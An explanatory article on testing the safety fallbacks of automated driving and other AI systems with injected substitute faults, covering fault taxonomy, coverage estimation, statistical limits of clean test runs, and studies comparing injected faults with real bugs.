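# Testing AI Safety Fallbacks with Substitute Faults: When the Results Hold for Real Failures

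## Safety fallbacks and the faults used to test them

A safety fallback is what a system does to stay safe when its main function has failed or can no longer be trusted. A self-driving car may brake to a halt, a robot may switch to a simpler controller, a language-model service may send requests to a second model, and any of them may hand the job to a person. Developers want to test the fallback before they need it, but real failures rarely happen during a test. Testers therefore cause faults, errors or failures on purpose, a practice called fault injection, and use the system's response as evidence of how it would handle real failures. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the substitutes resemble real failures.

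Suppose a self-driving car's perception program turns sensor readings into a list of obstacles and sends the list to the planning program many times a second. To test the fallback, a tester kills the perception program. A monitor detects the missing messages within half a second and the car brakes to a halt, so the fallback passes. Months later, the perception program appears to be running normally but sends an empty list while a stationary lorry blocks the lane. Because the messages arrive on time and in the right format, nothing triggers the fallback, although every part of it would have worked.

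This case is hypothetical, but its parts are ordinary. As of version 5.5, the *Monitor* module in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, checks whether a process is running, whether its data are intact and how often they arrive. An empty list from a running program passes the process and data-rate checks. It would probably pass the integrity check too, unless that check specifically looks for empty lists.

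In *HALO*, Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) rated how often each kind of failure happens on a real, full-size driverless racing car. They rated a program crash or freeze, the easiest failure to stage, as "remote", meaning no more than once a season, because simulation usually catches the bugs behind it. They rated unsafe behaviour computed from healthy data as "frequent", meaning every time the car is on the track. For example, the perception software may miss the opponent every few seconds during an overtake. Both kinds of failure got the highest severity rating. These are one team's ratings of one car, not measured rates.

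### What has to happen for a fallback to work

For a fallback to work, five things must happen in order: a fault takes effect, a monitor detects it, the system selects a response, control passes to the fallback, and the system reaches a safe state and stays in it. Each step can fail on its own. The fallback's coverage is the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, given that a fault has occurred.

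An injected fault may never affect the fallback. A bug does nothing if its code doesn't run during the test, so testers call a fault "activated" only when it takes effect. An activated fault can also fade before it causes a failure. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead. The software keeps tracking a known object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. A tester who hides the stopped car for one frame will see no effect.

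The runtime monitor watches the main function, detects faults and triggers the fallback. Most simple monitors use a heartbeat, a signal that a healthy program sends at a fixed rate, and raise the alarm when it doesn't arrive within a set time limit. On the racing car, the software tolerates 500 milliseconds without satellite positions, because at 40 metres per second the car covers 20 metres in that time, the longest distance the team felt safe driving on estimates alone. For signals from race control the limit is 25 seconds, since parts of the track have no radio reception. A tester who cuts a signal permanently will always trip such a timer, but a loose connector that repeatedly drops the signal for 400 milliseconds will not.

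The system then chooses a response based on the diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to a wrong response. Autoware, another open-source driving system, combines the error levels of its functional units in a graph, which Autoware's *Diagnostics* likens to a fault tree. If the perception unit has an "OK" status while its output is wrong, the units that depend on it inherit the mistake unless an independent check contradicts it. The right response can also depend on the situation. When the racing car's laser scanner stops sending data, the software alerts a human at the base station, who may let the car continue if it is alone on the track but may need to stop it if an opponent is near.

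Switching control also requires working components, which the fault may have disabled. Harder and colleagues therefore designed several layers of fallback. Normally, the stop routine sends the speed controller a request to bring the car to zero. If the stop routine has failed, the monitor sends that request instead. If the speed controller has failed, the monitor sends a moderate brake command directly to the program that commands the actuators. If that program has failed too, the only remaining option is to shut off the engine. Killing one program tests one of these layers and provides little evidence about the others.

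The last link is the safe state. For automated vehicles, engineers call it the minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The racing car's speed controller holds this state by keeping its target speed at zero until five seconds have passed without a stop request, so that an intermittent fault cannot set the car moving again. A stop that would pass a test on an empty track can still be dangerous in traffic. Carscoops, a motoring news site, reported that several Baidu robotaxis halted on highways in the Chinese city of Wuhan and that a driver ran into the back of one. Baidu attributed the stops to "system malfunctions".

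### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the definitions that work in this area relies on. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to decide where the chain of causes begins. For the missed lorry, the fault might be a lack of lorries seen from that angle in the training data, the error a detection score inside the network that is too low, and the failure the missing entry in the obstacle list.

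Which label applies depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The missing entry is a failure of the perception program, but an external fault for the planner that receives the list, so "fault injection" can describe very different experiments. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the term for automated driving as the deliberate insertion of "faults, errors or failures". Under this definition, a tester who damages a chip and a tester who deletes one object from a list are both injecting faults.

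A tester can insert a fault, an error or a failure. After inserting a fault, such as a wrong line of code, the tester waits for the system to produce the fault's real consequences, but many runs produce none because the fault stays dormant. Inserting an error, such as a changed value in memory, skips the wait for activation, though the program may still overwrite the value before using it. Forcing a component to fail takes effect every time, but the tester must assume how the component fails, and that assumption is often in doubt.

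A failure mode is a distinct way of failing. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures of content (the output is wrong), failures of timing (the output comes too early or too late) and halts (the output stops changing or stops coming). They also separate failures that the system signals to its users from those it doesn't. Killing a process causes a halt. If a perception system reports an empty road where a lorry stands and gives no warning, that is an unsignalled content failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a component "fail-stop" if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting. Killing the process would be a fair test of such a component, but a neural network that produces object lists is not fail-stop, because it can also keep running and produce wrong lists.

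Different fields use "silent" in nearly opposite senses. In the 2004 taxonomy, a silent failure produces no output at all, so a heartbeat monitor catches it. In research on driver behaviour, such as *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a silent failure leaves the driver unaware of the danger. That paper's examples include the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. The hardware term "silent data corruption" is close to this second sense and means that a chip gives wrong results without any error signal.

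The fault, error or failure that a test induces is a substitute fault, or proxy, for the real one that the fallback must handle. The fault model is the stated set of faults that a test injects, with their places, times and sizes. Representativeness is how closely the injected faults match real ones in kind, frequency and effect. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016), a survey of the field, treats "fault representativeness" as one of the goals that shaped how the methods evolved.

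### Where testers inject

Fault injection began in the 1970s with engineers who shorted connections on circuit boards. Testers now inject faults at any level, from the physics of a chip to the street around a car.

| Place of injection | What the tester controls | Real events the test skips |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation, voltage or heat applied to hardware | Dose, moment, rough area of the chip | Software bugs, slow wear, manufacturing defects |
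| Bits in memory or registers | Exact bit, moment, momentary or permanent change | Faults in circuits that software cannot reach, damage that hits many parts at once |
| Program code | Type of mistake and its location | Wrong requirements, bugs that arise from several programs interacting |
| Messages and interfaces | Loss, delay, altered values, error codes | Whatever went wrong inside the sender, and its effect on neighbouring programs |
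| Sensor signals | Noise, offset, freezing, dropout | Faults in later processing, one cause that disturbs several sensors together |
| Output of the AI component | The wrong answer, its size and duration | The route to that answer, including warning signs inside the model |
| Surroundings | Weather, light, objects, other traffic | Broken hardware and software, scenes that nobody thought to build |

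*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard fault models at the level of bits. A bit flip inverts a value and represents a passing disturbance, such as a particle strike. A "stuck-at" fault holds a value at 0 or 1 and represents permanent damage. Experiments are needed to establish whether a flipped bit behaves like a real hardware fault.

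Changes to program code raise a different problem, because test runs may never execute the changed code. *Evaluating Distortion in Fault Injection Experiments*, by van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and Tanenbaum, distinguishes the faults that a tool inserts from those that the program executes, and the executed faults can differ a lot from the inserted ones even when the inserted ones are realistic. The code that test runs miss tends to be error-handling code, which includes a good part of any fallback.

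Injecting faults at a driving system's sensors or interfaces lets the tester target dangerous situations. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) describes a framework that uses hazard analysis to find the conditions in which a control action would be unsafe, such as a certain distance and speed relative to the car in front, and then corrupts the radar and car-sensor outputs when those conditions occur. This should find dangerous cases much faster than random injection. But it doesn't measure how often a real radar would fail under those conditions, so the share of dangerous runs doesn't estimate risk on the road.

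Forcing the AI component's output gives the most control. Killing the process is one form of this, because it forces the output to be nothing. However, this method leaves out the other alarms, data errors and lost resources that a real fault brings with it. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that faults early in a perception pipeline propagate through it. Such a fault might disturb the position estimate as well as the obstacle list. A test that edits only the list leaves the fallback with an undisturbed position estimate, which can make the test too easy. The omission can also make a test too hard, if the monitor would have used the missing effects to detect the fault.

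The surroundings differ somewhat from the other entries in the table because when a perception model misreads an unusual scene, no part has broken, and the scene is the closest thing to an identifiable trigger. Changing the scene therefore comes close to reproducing the real cause of such failures, as long as the simulated scene affects the model the way a real one would.

### The main fallbacks in AI systems

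In a common design, a complex component does the work and a simple monitor blocks its output when that output leaves a safe range. Skoglund and colleagues apply this to an AI model that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds, where an underestimate can lead to overcharging and, at worst, a runaway rise in temperature. They insist that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the AI component, because otherwise safety still depends partly on the AI. The failure modes they list include signals out of range, constant offsets, oscillation, and signals stuck at a value within the valid range. A range check catches an out-of-range signal but misses a plausible charge level that has stopped changing. To catch that, the monitor needs other evidence, such as voltage and temperature.

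When the simple component is a backup controller that takes over the driving, it relies on input from a perception system, as *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out. If the main planner uses the same perception system, the backup controller steers by the same empty list. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both the main function and its fallback, or many units at once. A test that crashes only the main planner will not reveal it.

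Backup models face a similar threat. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a car with several perception models, each of which produces its own object list. A monitor compares the lists and excludes any model whose output is inconsistent, and the system fuses the remaining lists. A tester can corrupt one model's list and check that the monitor excludes that model. But fog that misleads all the models in the same way produces no inconsistency, so the monitor excludes nothing. The backup need not be another AI model, and switching to it usually reduces performance. The racing car has a position estimate that updates 100 times a second. When the estimate's uncertainty grows too large, the software falls back on raw satellite positions, which update 20 times a second, and the car slows down to match.

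Some stop manoeuvres are gentler than others. Harder and colleagues treat the emergency stop, which locks the brakes and shuts off the engine, as a last resort because it can make the car lose grip and spin at high speed. Plain shutdown works for systems that are harmless when off, such as a battery charger, but is a poor fallback for a moving vehicle.

The remaining fallback is a person, either a driver who takes the wheel or an operator who watches from a distance. People are slower than software, and they need to know that something is wrong. *From Awareness to Intent* cites an experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving by hand. People also react to everything else that is going on, which a staged test may not reproduce. The simulator tests of pilots for Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, left out alarms that came with the real failure.

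### Why testers seldom use real failures

The first obstacle to testing fallbacks on real failures instead of substitutes is that real failures are rare. Van der Kouwe and colleagues say that finding enough real software faults for such a test is normally not an option. The problem is worse in mature systems, because the bugs that survive testing are mostly the ones that are hard to trigger. Avižienis and colleagues call these elusive faults. Their activation depends on complex combinations of internal state and outside requests that occur rarely and can be very difficult to reproduce. Even with a full record of such a failure, a tester may be unable to make it happen again.

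Waiting for real failures is also dangerous and expensive. Failing to detect an opponent at racing speed can wreck two cars, and it would be unethical to wait for a car to miss a pedestrian. Track time is scarce even without crashes. Harder and colleagues write that they had too little of it to test each module rigorously, and they offer one recorded example for each of their three kinds of fault. These examples show that the mechanisms can work on a real car, but they don't establish a success rate.

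Real failures also lack ground truth, an independent record of what was there and what went wrong. If a perception program misses a lorry and reports an empty road, its log also shows an empty road, and someone has to establish by other means that the lorry was there. A simulator provides this record. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) tests its monitors on Apollo in a simulator that supplies the true obstacles and the active failure modes at each moment, so the researchers can count every missed alarm. Neural networks add a further problem, because even an engineer who knows that the output was wrong may find no faulty line or part, and so no fault to copy into the next test.

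Testers use substitute faults because real ones are scarce. The same scarcity makes it hard to check whether an injected fault resembles real faults, since that requires a collection of real faults to compare it with.

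## When a substitute fault can stand in for a real one

A tester who cannot collect enough real failures can still argue that a substitute is good enough, because a fallback responds only to what reaches it. If a bug stops a car's obstacle list from arriving one day and a tester's kill command stops it another day, the car should respond the same way both times, provided nothing else differs for the monitor, the backup controller or the brakes. The tester can then ignore the real fault's cause and reproduce only its effects at the fallback's boundary, meaning the signals and resources that pass between the fallback and the rest of the system.

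Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, write that an injected fault combines with the system's activity at the time to produce an error pattern, and that this pattern is the actual test input for the fault-tolerance mechanism. Two faults that produce the same error pattern are therefore the same test, even if their origins differ. Because the system's activity helps determine the pattern, a perception crash on an empty straight and the same crash during an overtake are different tests of the emergency stop.

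Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, go further and treat the outcome as determined by the fault and the "demand", meaning all the inputs and stored values at one moment. For any exact pair of fault and demand, the monitor either always catches the failure or always misses it. They use probability only because nobody knows which pair will occur next. In this idealised model, a substitute that reproduces a pair exactly needs only one trial.

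### What has to match

A substitute fault has to give the monitor the same signals as the real one. When a tester kills a process, the operating system closes its network connections, whereas a process stuck in an endless loop keeps them open and sends nothing. If the monitor only checks for a heartbeat, it detects the same loss of heartbeat in both cases, so killing the process is a fair substitute for the endless loop. If it also checks the connections, it receives different signals, and the substitution fails. Adding a check to the monitor can therefore invalidate old test results, even if nothing else changes. The same problem arises with a monitor that reads a perception network's confidence scores. If a tester deletes a lorry from the output list but leaves the scores alone, they still indicate a lorry, which they might not do if the network had missed it.

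The signals also need the same timing. Arlat and Crouzet (1996), in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*, note that a system's dependability is very sensitive to both how often the fallback succeeds and how quickly. Arlat and colleagues therefore define coverage as the probability that the right response has happened by time t after the fault. This probability usually levels off below 1, because some faults never get the right response. If an experiment ends before any response, the tester can't tell whether the response was late or would never have come. This may not matter for a moving car, since stopping after a collision counts as a failure. In that case, the time available to avoid the collision should determine how long the tester waits for a response.

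A fallback needs memory, processor time, electrical power and working actuators, which are easy to overlook because they don't show up in the monitor's log. If the main planner crashes because the computer has run out of memory, the backup controller may be unable to start. If a tester kills the planner instead, the operating system frees the planner's memory, so the backup has more available than before. The monitor gets the same signal in both cases, but the fallback has an easier job in the test than it would after the real fault.

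Finally, a test has to make as many units fail at once as the real failure would. A remote operator who can guide one stopped robotaxi past an obstacle may be unable to help fifty of them. Faults can also coincide inside a single machine. In a report on digital control systems for nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that an undetected fault can lie dormant until a second one arrives, leaving the system with a combination of active faults that its designers may not have planned for. A tester who injects one fault into a healthy system and resets everything after each run will never create this combination. Theorists have long modeled such complications. For example, Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, examined two types of event that interfere with a recovery already under way.

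Under the boundary argument, testers can check what happens after a neural network misses a lorry without explaining why the miss occurred. They still have to know what the miss looked like at the boundary, including its timing and side effects, and that again requires records of real failures.

### Coverage as a weighted average

Even if a substitute perfectly matches one real fault, the tester can't learn from it how often the fallback will work, because real failures come in several modes. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider (1969), in *Reliability modeling techniques for self-repairing computer systems*, faced this problem at IBM with computers that replace a broken module with a spare. They summarized the whole recovery process in a single number, the coverage factor, defined as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage. In their models, this number strongly affected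 a system's reliability.

With several failure modes, coverage is a weighted average:

c = Σ p(m) · s(m)

Here p(m) is the share of real failures that fall into mode m, and s(m) is the probability that the fallback succeeds in that mode. The shares add up to 1. The NRC report gives the version for individual faults, in which each fault counts as 1 if the system handles it and 0 if it doesn't, weighted by its probability of occurring. Grouping the faults by mode produces the formula above, so s(m) is itself an average over the faults in mode m. For example, "frozen output" may include freezes of half a second and of ten seconds, and a tester who injects only the long ones will get the wrong s(m).

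In this invented example, a fallback always handles crashes, handles frozen output 60% of the time, and almost never handles the loss of a power supply it shares with the main function.

| Failure mode | Share of real failures | Fallback succeeds | Contribution to coverage | Contribution to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 90% | 100% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Frozen output | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
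| Shared power loss | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| All modes | 100% | | 94.9% | 5.1% |

The true coverage is 94.9%, so the fallback misses about one real failure in twenty. A tester who injects only crashes sees no misses. Power loss makes up 2% of the failures but more than a third of the misses.

One way a test can go wrong is by injecting the modes in the wrong proportions. If the tester runs 1,000 trials of each mode, the fallback succeeds in about 1,650 of the 3,000, which suggests a coverage of 55%. A tester who knows the real shares can easily correct this by multiplying each mode's success rate by its real share and adding the results, which brings the estimate back to 94.9%. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) and *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) cover the statistics of this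 approach, in which testers divide the faults and activities into groups and sample each group separately.

The NRC report calls the 55% figure the "forced coverage", because the tester has forced a fault mix on the system, and it relates the two figures by a short equation:

true coverage = forced coverage + covariance(success, real frequency ÷ test frequency)

The covariance is taken over the faults in the test. It's negative when the fallback misses most of the faults that the test underrepresents, and the forced coverage is then too high. The NRC report calls giving every fault the same weight a conservative choice when nobody knows the real frequencies, which is true for the three modes in the invented example but not in general. If the shares of crashes and power losses were swapped, the true coverage would be 11.3%, but equal weights would still give 55%.

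The other mistake is to leave out a failure mode. Its test frequency is then zero, so the ratio in the equation is undefined and there are no results to reweight. For example, even a million crash tests provide no evidence about what happens when the power fails. The only remedies are to inject the missing mode or find other evidence about it.

Reweighting also needs real frequencies, which fault injection can't supply. The NRC report lists as a common misconception the belief that fault injection estimates failure rates, since those rates depend on physical processes such as heat damage and particle strikes, and engineers estimate them from field data. A small error in the shares can matter. If power loss made up 6% of the failures instead of 2%, and crashes 86% instead of 90%, coverage would fall to 91.1% with no change to the fallback. The test shares need checking too. Van der Kouwe and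 colleagues point out that if the bugs that activate during a test tend to be easier to recover from, a recovery mechanism looks better than it is.

### Weighting by situation

The situations in which failures occur also need weights. Popov and Strigini describe an easy mistake, which is to measure the monitor's coverage in each class of inputs and then average the results by how often each class occurs. The result is wrong whenever the main function fails more often in some classes than in others.

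Another invented example shows how large the error can be. A perception system processes 900,000 daytime scenes and 100,000 night scenes. It fails on one daytime scene in 10,000 and one night scene in 1,000, so there are 90 failures by day and 100 by night. The monitor catches 99% of the daytime failures and 50% of the night ones. Weighting these two rates by the number of scenes gives a coverage of 94.1%, which would leave about 11 failures undetected. But more than half of the failures happen at night, so the monitor's actual coverage is 73.2%, and it misses about 51 failures.

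The error again comes from a covariance, this time between how hard a situation is for the main function and how well the monitor performs in it. In the example, both do badly at night. Popov and Strigini stress that the sign of this covariance is generally unknown, so the tempting method doesn't even give a safe upper or lower limit. They conclude that coverage describes a monitor together with a particular main function in a particular environment, not the monitor alone. In principle, a change in the faults or the demands can move coverage anywhere between 0 and 1. They consider the extremes unlikely, but say that anyone who applies a figure to a new setting has to justify their estimate of the likely error.

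Improving the main function can even make the system less safe. Popov and Strigini describe an engineer who fixes a bug whose effects the monitor caught and, in doing so, introduces another whose effects it misses. Retraining a neural network poses the same risk. The new network may make fewer mistakes overall, but some of them will probably be new, and the coverage measured with the old network is a poor guide to how many of those the monitor will catch.

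### What a run without misses shows

Testers often report that a fallback passed every trial. To see what such a result is worth, let q be the unknown probability that the fallback misses a fault in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. A large q makes a clean run unlikely, so the tester can look for the q at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

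(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded to the nearest whole number. After 3,000 trials with no misses, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 0.1%.

This holds only for the kind of fault in the test. In the first invented example, the 3,000 trials were all crashes. Without any evidence about the other two modes, the tester has to allow for the possibility that the fallback fails in them every time:

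0.90 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 100% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 10.1%

So the overall miss rate could still be a hundred times higher than 0.1% despite the clean run. Even three million clean crash trials would only lower the limit from 10.1% to 10.0%. The tester would learn far more from a few trials of the other modes. Two power losses would have a 99.75% chance of revealing at least one miss, and ten frozen outputs would have a 99.4% chance.

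The 0.1% limit applies only if all 3,000 faults took effect. Arlat and colleagues regard a trial in which the fault never activates as not significant when the aim is to measure coverage of errors, so if only 600 of the faults took effect, the limit is 0.5%. The trials must also be independent draws from the situations in which real crashes would happen. Killing the same process at the same point of the same simulated drive 3,000 times gives little more information than doing it once.

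The 10.1% limit assumes that crashes make up 90% of failures. If the tester can justify only 80%, the limit rises to 20.1%. This weaker limit may still be worth stating. Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, argues that regulators are right to welcome "backup claims", which are weaker limits that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. A developer who believes that the miss rate is 0.1% could add that it is at most 20.1% even if the fallback misses every failure of an untested type.

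### Can simple faults represent complicated ones?

Real bugs can be much more complicated than the faults that a tool inserts. The best-known argument that this doesn't matter comes from mutation testing, a method for judging a set of software tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change such as an "and" turned into an "or", and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails on a changed copy, or mutant, it "kills" the mutant. This happens only if the test reaches the changed code, the change alters the program's state, and the wrong state affects an output that the test checks.

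DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward introduced the method in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). It assumes that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct. It also assumes that tests sensitive enough to detect all simple faults will detect most complicated ones, because complicated faults are combinations of simple ones. This second assumption is called the coupling hypothesis. If it held for fallbacks, a monitor that catches every simple injected fault would also catch most real bugs.

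The theoretical case for coupling is that faults rarely cancel out. For example, a program that should return a distance unchanged might have one fault that doubles the distance and another that then subtracts 4. A test with a distance of 4 detects either fault alone, since the program returns 8 or 0. With both faults, the program returns 4, which is correct, so the test misses them. But the faults cancel only at a distance of 4, so almost any second test would catch them. At a distance of 10, for instance, the program returns 16. When outputs can take thousands of values, two unrelated errors will seldom cancel in every test.

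That argument is weaker for monitors, whose output may have only two values, alarm or no alarm. If one fault reverses the output and a later fault reverses it again, they cancel on every input where both take effect. A test set can easily miss any inputs where only one of them does.

A more basic difficulty is that a software test comes with the correct answer, while a monitor in operation usually has to run without it. Popov and Strigini illustrate this with a program that calculates the sine of a number and a checker that raises an alarm if the result is above 1 or too large relative to the input. If the program outputs 0.2 when the correct value is 0.9, the result passes both checks, even if the checker has no bugs. They call this a partial checker because its specification leaves some wrong outputs undetected. If simple injected faults tend to produce absurd values and real bugs tend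 to produce plausible ones, the checker will perform well in the test but badly in use.

Some faults, such as missing requirements, don't fit the hypothesis well because they are hard to describe as combinations of small slips. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, argues that injected faults should resemble the ones that escape the development process, and those have already survived the developers' tests. The assumption about competent programmers has no obvious counterpart for neural networks, since nobody writes the weights by hand. Researchers have tested coupling on real bugs in ordinary programs, but even a strong result there would not establish p(m), the frequency of each kind of failure.

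### Finding defects, ranking designs and estimating probabilities

How closely a substitute fault must match a real one depends on what the tester wants to learn. The match can be loosest when the goal is to find defects, because the substitute only has to produce an effect that some real fault could also produce. If cutting the power disables the backup controller, the engineers have found a weakness whether power cuts make up 2% of failures or 0.02%. For this purpose, the NRC report recommends "stressors", awkward cases in which the fault handling may be imperfect, and says that the experiments must be repeatable so that engineers can check their fixes. Popov and Strigini are sceptical about most other uses of fault injection for software faults, but they call it "certainly useful" for debugging. They also accept it as a minimum standard, by which an assessor may reject any product that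 can't tolerate a certain set of injected faults.

Passing a fault-injection test is much less informative than failing one. Bertolino and Strigini note in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that no testing short of exhaustive testing can prove that a program has no faults. A fallback that has passed every injection may therefore still be faulty.

Popov and Strigini argue that a rough match between substitute and real faults is not always enough to rank two designs. Each product has its own real faults, so the gap between measured and true coverage may differ from product to product, and the best product may get the worst results. In a variation on the invented example, design A is the fallback from the table, and design B succeeds in 99% of crashes, 95% of frozen outputs and 90% of power losses. A crash-only test ranks A first, by 100% to 99%. Over all real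 failures, B is better, with a coverage of 98.5% against 94.9%.

Wrong frequencies can't reverse the ranking of two designs if one does at least as well as the other in every failure mode. That design's coverage is at least as high however often each mode occurs. But the tester has to include every mode and get the success rate within each one right.

Using substitute faults to estimate a probability has the strictest requirements, because their modes, frequencies and situations must all match those of real faults. It also has the largest benefit. If a main function fails once in 1,000 hours and the target is at most one unhandled failure in a million hours, testing the whole system directly would take about three million hours without an unhandled failure to reach 95% confidence. If the main function's failure rate is already known, the tester only has to show that the fallback misses at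 most one failure in 1,000. That would take 3,000 injected faults, all handled by the fallback. The time saved depends entirely on the assumption that the injected faults are a fair sample of the real ones.

Popov and Strigini describe a case where this assumption is reasonable. Cosmic rays occasionally disturb computers, and a tester can expose a computer to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles and the same spread across the hardware. Faults then occur more often, but there's no reason to expect different kinds of fault. The main danger is that a second particle strikes before the system has recovered from the first, which would rarely happen in normal use. The tester can check for this by comparing the time between faults with the recovery time. The same argument doesn't work for software bugs, because an injected bug's chance of escaping the fallback may be unrelated to that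 of the bugs already in the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show how slow it would be to wait for real bugs instead of using substitutes. They cite the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, which formally excludes software faults. By the 3/n rule, confirming such a rate directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Finding and fixing bugs also brings diminishing returns, because the hard-to-trigger ones are left until last. After the 40th failure in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

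Rare faults of this kind are a problem for the coverage formula too. Each has a tiny p(m), but there may be a great many, and a tester can't inject a failure mode that nobody has seen or thought of. Popov and Strigini complain that many papers on fault injection acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of faults but don't discuss how far those results apply. They ask researchers to check predictions from fault injection against the same measures taken in real operation.

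## Injected program faults compared with real bugs

Popov and Strigini propose checking the predictions of fault injection against real operation, but this is hard to do for a whole fallback because real failures are so rare. Comparing injected faults with real bugs in ordinary programs is easier, and researchers have done this since the 1990s. Their results depend on how the tester imitates the bug and on whether the researchers compare the faults themselves, the errors those faults cause or the failures that follow.

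A tester can imitate a bug by changing the program's code or by corrupting a value while the unchanged program runs. Suppose a car should brake if the gap to the car in front is under 30 metres or closing faster than 10 metres per second, and a programmer forgot the second condition. If the tester deletes that condition from a correct program, it fails exactly when the real buggy program would, during a fast approach while the gap is still 30 metres or more. The tester could instead overwrite the result "brake" with "don't brake" at run time. Doing this at random moments will cause some failures when the gap is 5 metres, where the program with the real bug would still brake.

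A corrupted value therefore imitates a bug only if the tester also reproduces the circumstances in which the bug would produce it. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996), in *Generation of an Error Set that Emulates Software Faults*, define each error by its type, its location and the condition for injecting it. They derived their errors from bugs encountered in one release of a large IBM operating system. The mix of error types resembled that in another operating system, Tandem's Guardian90, so such data may partly carry over between products. Testers without records like these usually flip bits or insert extreme values instead.

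### Corrupted values as stand-ins for bugs

Christmansson, Hiller and Rimén (1998), in *An Experimental Comparison of Fault and Error Injection*, tried both methods on a controller that stops landing aircraft with a cable across the runway. They put 200 simple faults into the code, such as a wrong assignment or a wrong check, and ran each one with eight combinations of aircraft and speed, for 1,600 runs. They also prepared 675 errors, which were flipped bits in memory, flipped bits in processor registers and short delays. They injected each error every eight milliseconds for 40 seconds, again with all eight combinations, for 5,400 runs. The main advantage of the errors was that all 675 took only two and a half minutes to prepare, while a single code fault took almost two minutes.

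The code faults caused no visible failure in 52% of runs, compared with 55% for flipped memory bits, 26% for delays and 17% for register flips. By this rough measure, memory errors behaved like coding mistakes and register errors were far more destructive. Christmansson and colleagues suggest memory errors as a test method that needs few resources, though they rank injecting errors at fixed times as the least accurate of their techniques.

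They also measured how strongly each factor was associated with the kind of failure, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For code faults, the landing, meaning the aircraft and its speed, had a stronger association (0.42) than the type of mistake (0.28). For injected errors, the type of error had a stronger association (0.85) than the landing (0.60). A tester who tries many kinds of bit flip during a single landing may therefore see a wide variety of failures but still miss many of the kinds that coding mistakes would produce.

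This experiment has two large gaps. The 200 mistakes were not real bugs, and the researchers picked them at random because they had no data on which mistakes programmers had made in this system. The controller also had no way to handle faults, so the results can't show whether a fallback would have worked equally well for both kinds of injection.

Christmansson and colleagues also tried to design an error that would exactly reproduce the first effect of each of the 200 mistakes. They failed for 15, although every mistake was confined to a single statement. Real bugs are harder to reproduce. In an experiment published in 2000, Madeira, Costa and Vieira compared real bugs with the errors that a tool called Xception could inject, and found that the tool could not emulate about 44% of the bugs. *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014)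 explains that bit flips are unsuitable for bugs that involve several statements and complex data structures. The 44% is a share of the bugs in one collection. The share of failures in operation that the tool cannot emulate may differ, because some bugs cause many more failures than others.

Lanzaro and colleagues studied what a buggy component passes on to the rest of the system, which is also what a fallback has to handle. They made 2,957 code changes, one at a time, in three widely used software libraries: SQLite (a database), Libxml2 (which reads and writes XML files) and Libbzip2 (which compresses data). For each change, they traced every write to memory that the calling program could access and compared these writes with those made by the correct library. Existing tools typically imitate a faulty library by corrupting a single bit or byte, or by returning an error code.

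The code changes usually did more damage than that. Among those that corrupted shared data, 50% to 60% affected more than eight bytes, and the median was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library. About three quarters of the wrong return values were accompanied by corrupted memory. In SQLite and Libbzip2 all of them were, while in Libxml2, 59 of 132 were not. A tester who makes SQLite return an error code but leaves its memory intact omits this accompanying effect and gives the fallback an easier test than the bugs would. With the bugs, a program that retries after the error may be working with damaged data.

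Wrong return values accounted for 75.6% of failed runs with Libbzip2 but 22.5% with SQLite, so a monitor that checks only return values would miss most SQLite failures. If a tester injected only wrong return values, the same monitor could detect every injected fault.

Lanzaro and colleagues used code changes to stand in for real bugs because mature libraries such as SQLite have too few known bugs for an experiment of this size. Their findings are strong evidence that a corrupted byte is a poor substitute for a code change, but they apply to real bugs only to the extent that the code changes are realistic.

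### Code changes and the bugs that survive testing

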